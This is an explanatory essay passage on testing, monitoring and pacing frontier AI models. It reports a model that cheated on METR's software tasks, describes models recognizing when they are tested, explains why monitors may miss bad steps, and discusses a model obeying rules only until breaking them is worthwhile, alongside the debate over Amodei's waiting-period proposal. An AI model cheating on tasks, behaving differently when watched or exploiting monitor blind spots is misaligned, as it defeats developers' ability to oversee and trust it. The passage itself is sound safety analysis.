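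Developers also test how models behave. They place a model in invented situations and look for lying, sabotage or attempts to get around the rules. They may let outsiders run tests too, as OpenAI did when it gave METR (2026) access to GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR tried to measure how long a software task the model could complete, but the answer depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. It detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. (OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication.)

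Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. The title of METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) states that the abilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure".

An advantage of monitoring is that nobody needs to imagine the situation beforehand. People or other AI models watch what a model does during its real work and often read its written reasoning. But the monitor has to recognize a bad step. People are too slow to read everything, and an older model may not understand what a newer one is doing. A copy of the newer model would understand but might share its blind spots, just as KataGo could not learn about loops by playing against itself.

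### Patterns that an agent can break

Tests and monitoring both use past behavior to predict future behavior. Abram Demski argues that intelligent agents can undo empirical patterns that are otherwise robust. Smallpox, for example, had infected people for thousands of years, and someone in 1800 could have used that record to predict that it would still infect people in 2000. But people decided to eradicate it and succeeded in the 1970s.

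A physical object usually keeps behaving the same way unless something interferes with it, but an agent may also change its behavior because it has learned something or gained a new ability. A model may obey the rules in ten thousand tests because it cares about the rules or because breaking them has not yet been worthwhile, and its record would look the same either way. A more capable successor will find more occasions when breaking the rules is worthwhile, so the record becomes less informative just as the developer starts to depend on it more.

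Records still have some value under Demski's argument. People rightly expect an honest friend to stay honest, partly because they think the friend wants to and would resist anything that threatened that honesty. The tiling theorems are meant to provide a similar guarantee by showing when an agent would choose to keep the properties that make it trustworthy. Developers cannot yet apply those theorems to their models, so they mostly have a record of past behavior without a good explanation of what sustains it.

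### A waiting period

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Two months later, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined possible legislation that would require developers to assess the risks of new models and let outsiders test them. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, which Anthropic has already begun to allow.

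Amodei also proposed a "speed limit". A developer that finishes a model much more capable than earlier ones would have to wait before using it to make future models more capable. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it. Amodei wants to prevent a chain in which each AI system builds the next without people intervening or understanding what is happening. He does not think AI can do this yet, but thinks it may be able to soon. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier.

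Critics mostly objected that the wait is too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the idea but estimated that it would not delay the most important developments by much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reached a similar conclusion about superintelligence (ASI):

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
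|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | 2 months | 3.5–5 months | – |

These estimates all come from forecasting models by the same group, the AI Futures Project, so they do not confirm each other. Lifland, who works there, calls his figures highly uncertain.

Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is short because researchers can carry on with the best model they already have. A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose a new model would make research $k$ times as fast as the old one does. During a wait of $W$ days, researchers using the old model get as much done as they would have done in $W/k$ days with the new one, so the wait costs them

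$$W\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

days. If the new model makes research 25% faster, a 60-day wait costs only 12 days. If it makes research five times as fast, the wait costs 48. The rule therefore slows developers down most when a new model is furthest ahead of the last one, which is also when experience with the old model is the poorest guide to the new one. Splitting the same progress into small steps would lengthen the total delay, provided the rule applied to every step. Ten models that each made research 25% faster would together make it more than nine times as fast, and the ten waits would cost 120 days in all, compared with about 54 for a single model that made the same jump.

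Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei proposes to slow down slightly when the driver ought to stop. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would give up great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also believes that developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

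Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which would probably require an agreement with China. Much of the dispute is therefore about how close anyone is to knowing when to trust a much smarter AI. A couple of months might be enough if developers already know what to look for, but otherwise they would spend the extra time running tests whose results they cannot interpret with confidence.

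A wait can still be useful because it keeps a new model from influencing its successors before people have examined it. Amodei's version restricts only work on making models more capable, so the new model could spend the time on alignment research, which is the use Carlsmith had in mind. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes allowing only safety testing. The developer would first give an auditor a digital fingerprint of the exact model, so that it can't test one version and use another. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to appear, for instance when many copies work together or when a model keeps memories over a long project. A 90-day test would still miss a problem that appears only after six months of work.
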